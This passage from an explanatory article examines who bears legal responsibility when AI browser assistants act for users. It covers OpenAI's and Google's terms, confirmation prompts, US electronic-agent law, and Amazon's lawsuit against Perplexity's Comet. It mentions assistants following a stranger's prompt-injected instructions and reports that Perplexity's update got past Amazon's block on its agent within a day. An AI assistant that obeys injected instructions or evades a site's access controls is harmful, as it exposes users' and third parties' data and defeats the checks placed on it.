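OpenAI doesn't define "related agentic features", so the Chrome extension may not be one. A separate section covers connected apps and makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through those apps. A user who turns on an app also authorises OpenAI to send relevant content to that app. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for the content after sending it, unless OpenAI owns the app's service.

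The service terms form part of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals, but people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. Consumer law in the EU and UK can stop a company from enforcing an unfair term, so a company can't use its terms to settle every question of responsibility in its own favour.

Perplexity similarly argued in court that its assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do, so any intent belongs to the user. This argument is reasonable when the assistant does what the user asked, but much less convincing after a prompt injection, when the assistant has followed a stranger's instructions.

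Terms like these only divide responsibility between the company and the user. Ruth hasn't agreed to them, so they can't remove any claim she might have against either.

### What a click on "confirm" changes

Neither Google nor OpenAI makes the user's responsibility depend on whether the assistant asked first. A confirmation mainly changes the evidence of what the user authorised. If Chrome showed her the bookings desk's full address and she approved the email, she would struggle to argue that she hadn't authorised it. If Chrome never asked, she could argue that she had authorised only an email to Ruth.

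Her position is different again if the confirmation request named Ruth but the email went to the bookings desk. In that case, she approved only an email to Ruth. To prove it, she would need a record of what the request displayed, which Chrome's browsing history doesn't provide.

A missing confirmation might also help her in a complaint against Google. The help page's wording, "aims to ask", would count against her, but she could point to the firmer "will ask" in Ismail's launch post. It's unclear how much weight a court would give that post.

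### The law on automated acts

US law allowed software to make contracts long before AI assistants existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts for someone without a person reviewing the action. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it at the time. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

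A hotel booking that Gemini completes could therefore bind the user even if she never saw the final page. If she saw it and confirmed, the booking looks more like her own act, carried out with a tool. A booking caused by a hostile page is a harder case, because neither law specifies whether the user is responsible for it.

The state law may also let someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system cancel the transaction, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the transaction. This gives online shops a reason to show a review page before taking an order. But the rule covers errors made by a person, so it may not help when a user's assistant picks the wrong date. It also doesn't require the assistant to ask the user anything.

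No general rule in the US, EU or UK appears to require an assistant to ask before it sends an ordinary message or books an appointment. Payments are an exception in Europe, where the standards mentioned earlier tie the customer's approval to the amount and the payee. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, but an assistant that manages a private calendar would not normally count as one.

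Google's confirmations for email and events are therefore largely its own design choice, and it could drop some of them.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website's owner may object to what an assistant does even if the user approved every step. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' signed-in accounts. Comet works much like auto browse. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

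Amazon had already told Perplexity to stay out. PPC Land reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from that October, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and an attack on user choice (Insurance Journal, 2025).

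Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from using Amazon accounts. According to Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* adds that she told Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained this way.

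The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the ban and heard the case in June. The judges struggled to find the right comparison. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone claiming that Apple has entered Amazon's systems. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, while Comet's assistant acts autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers.

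On 4 August the court ruled for Perplexity and lifted the ban. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, because the page goes to the user's browser first. The law is mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguity against liability. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

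According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether AI agents that act for users can legally access online platforms. The ruling is narrow, and Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other ways, including through tort claims (claims for harm outside a contract). It therefore doesn't establish that only the user is liable if, for example, an assistant emails the user's bank statement to a stranger.

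The reasoning also fits some products better than others. Auto browse, like Comet, clicks in the user's own browser. When Gemini Spark uses its remote browser, the requests come from Google's computers, so a court could reach a different conclusion about who accesses the website.

Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media contacts together on one page, and for a promotion it caused messages to go to users' Facebook friends. Users had agreed to share the promotion, but in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held the company liable under the same hacking law for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Smith treated that case as different, partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. He did not overrule it, so a user's consent may still not be enough for a service that sends messages through another company's platform.

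### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) explains in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

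At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

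Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access by contract, through the terms its customers accept. According to PPC Land, Perplexity had argued in its appeal that those terms bind only Amazon's users, not Perplexity. If so, a customer who turns on an assistant may be breaking her own agreement with Amazon, regardless of Perplexity's own legal position.

In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told people who tried to shop with it that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Users should check whether a site's terms allow an assistant before relying on it in an account they can't risk losing.

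### Should an assistant identify itself?

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began over the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to each website and that normally names the browser and its version. Amazon wanted the string from Perplexity's Comet browser to show when the assistant was active, and Perplexity chose not to do this. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the assistant.

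Amazon argues that businesses should be able to decide whether to deal with outside services. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also told the court that Comet put customers at risk. Smith found the evidence for this limited, partly because only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

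The case against making agents identify themselves is that a website can use the identification to shut out rivals. Smith wrote that the string Amazon wanted would let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity also accuses it of protecting its advertising, which an agent doesn't look at. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

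Search Engine Journal reports that traffic from AI browsers often looks the same to a website as an ordinary visit. Amazon detected Muse, though, so large companies with the resources to look for agents can sometimes find them, while a small clinic or venue probably can't.

Identification would make mail services and banks safer. A mail service that knew an assistant was acting could hold a new forwarding rule until the user approved it on her phone. Hossen's check on the website would need the same information. Identification would work only with honest assistants, because hostile software can send a false string. It would also be easier to accept if websites used the information to add checks rather than to exclude every assistant but their own. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not require them to make that distinction.

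### Accounts that belong to an employer

A work mailbox contains information about customers, patients and colleagues, and an employee can't give an assistant permission on those people's behalf. The employer usually has its own legal duties to protect that information, so it has a reason to decide which assistants employees may use.

According to Google's help page, Skills stay off for managed accounts until an administrator turns them on. But Google's documents conflict on this, so administrators should check their own settings.

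Google's paid version of Chrome for companies also limits an agent to what the employee it works for can access. Berschadski says companies can manage the permissions of browser extensions, which should help with assistants made by other companies, including OpenAI's. While auto browse is running, a log in the tab shows its reasoning and lets the employee step in.

Access limits work best against an agent that tries to get data it shouldn't have. They help much less when an employee is entitled to read a patient's file and the assistant sends a detail from it to the wrong patient. Data-loss rules might catch the detail if it matches a pattern, such as an account number, but a sentence about someone's illness is harder to recognise.

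The controls OpenAI gives organisations depend on their plan. Under its service terms, administrators of ChatGPT Business can add, suspend and remove members. On the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, they may also be able to read members' content and see logs of their use. Organisations can control which connected apps their workspace allows. These controls apply to the ChatGPT workspace, so they may not cover an employee who signs in to OpenAI's extension with a personal account. The company would then have to restrict the extension in Chrome.

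The logs also create a privacy problem, because an administrator investigating a misdirected email may read much of what an employee has asked the assistant. OpenAI leaves it to the organisation to obtain any consent it needs from its members, but these don't include the customers and patients whose details appear in the chats.

### Recipients and invitees

Google's privacy warnings for auto browse are about the user's own information, but other people wrote most of what is in an inbox. If Ruth emails the user that she is ill, the assistant can read that email once the user connects Gmail, and it might later mention her illness in a message rescheduling a meeting. Nobody would ask Ruth whether her illness can be shared, although Chrome should ask the user before it sends the message.

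OpenAI requires users to have permission for any account or payment method they give an agent. Its section on agents does not require them to have permission from the people whose messages are in the account. Google's help page does not describe any control that Ruth could use to keep her emails away from an assistant.

Data-protection law gives Ruth limited help. In the EU and UK, it generally exempts what a private person does for purely personal or household reasons, so the exemption would usually cover a friend who has an assistant sort her mail. It doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant, or an employer that uses one for business.

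Ruth may also not know that an assistant wrote to her. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. It is unclear whether this covers an email that an assistant writes and the user approves, since the email comes from the user's account. If Ruth believes the user wrote it, she may trust the date more than she should, or reply with something private, which the assistant can then read.

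A user can deal with some of this without waiting for the law. She can tell Ruth that an assistant sends the event details, so that Ruth knows to check the date on the workshop's page before setting out. She can also deny the assistant access to Gmail during tasks that don't need it.
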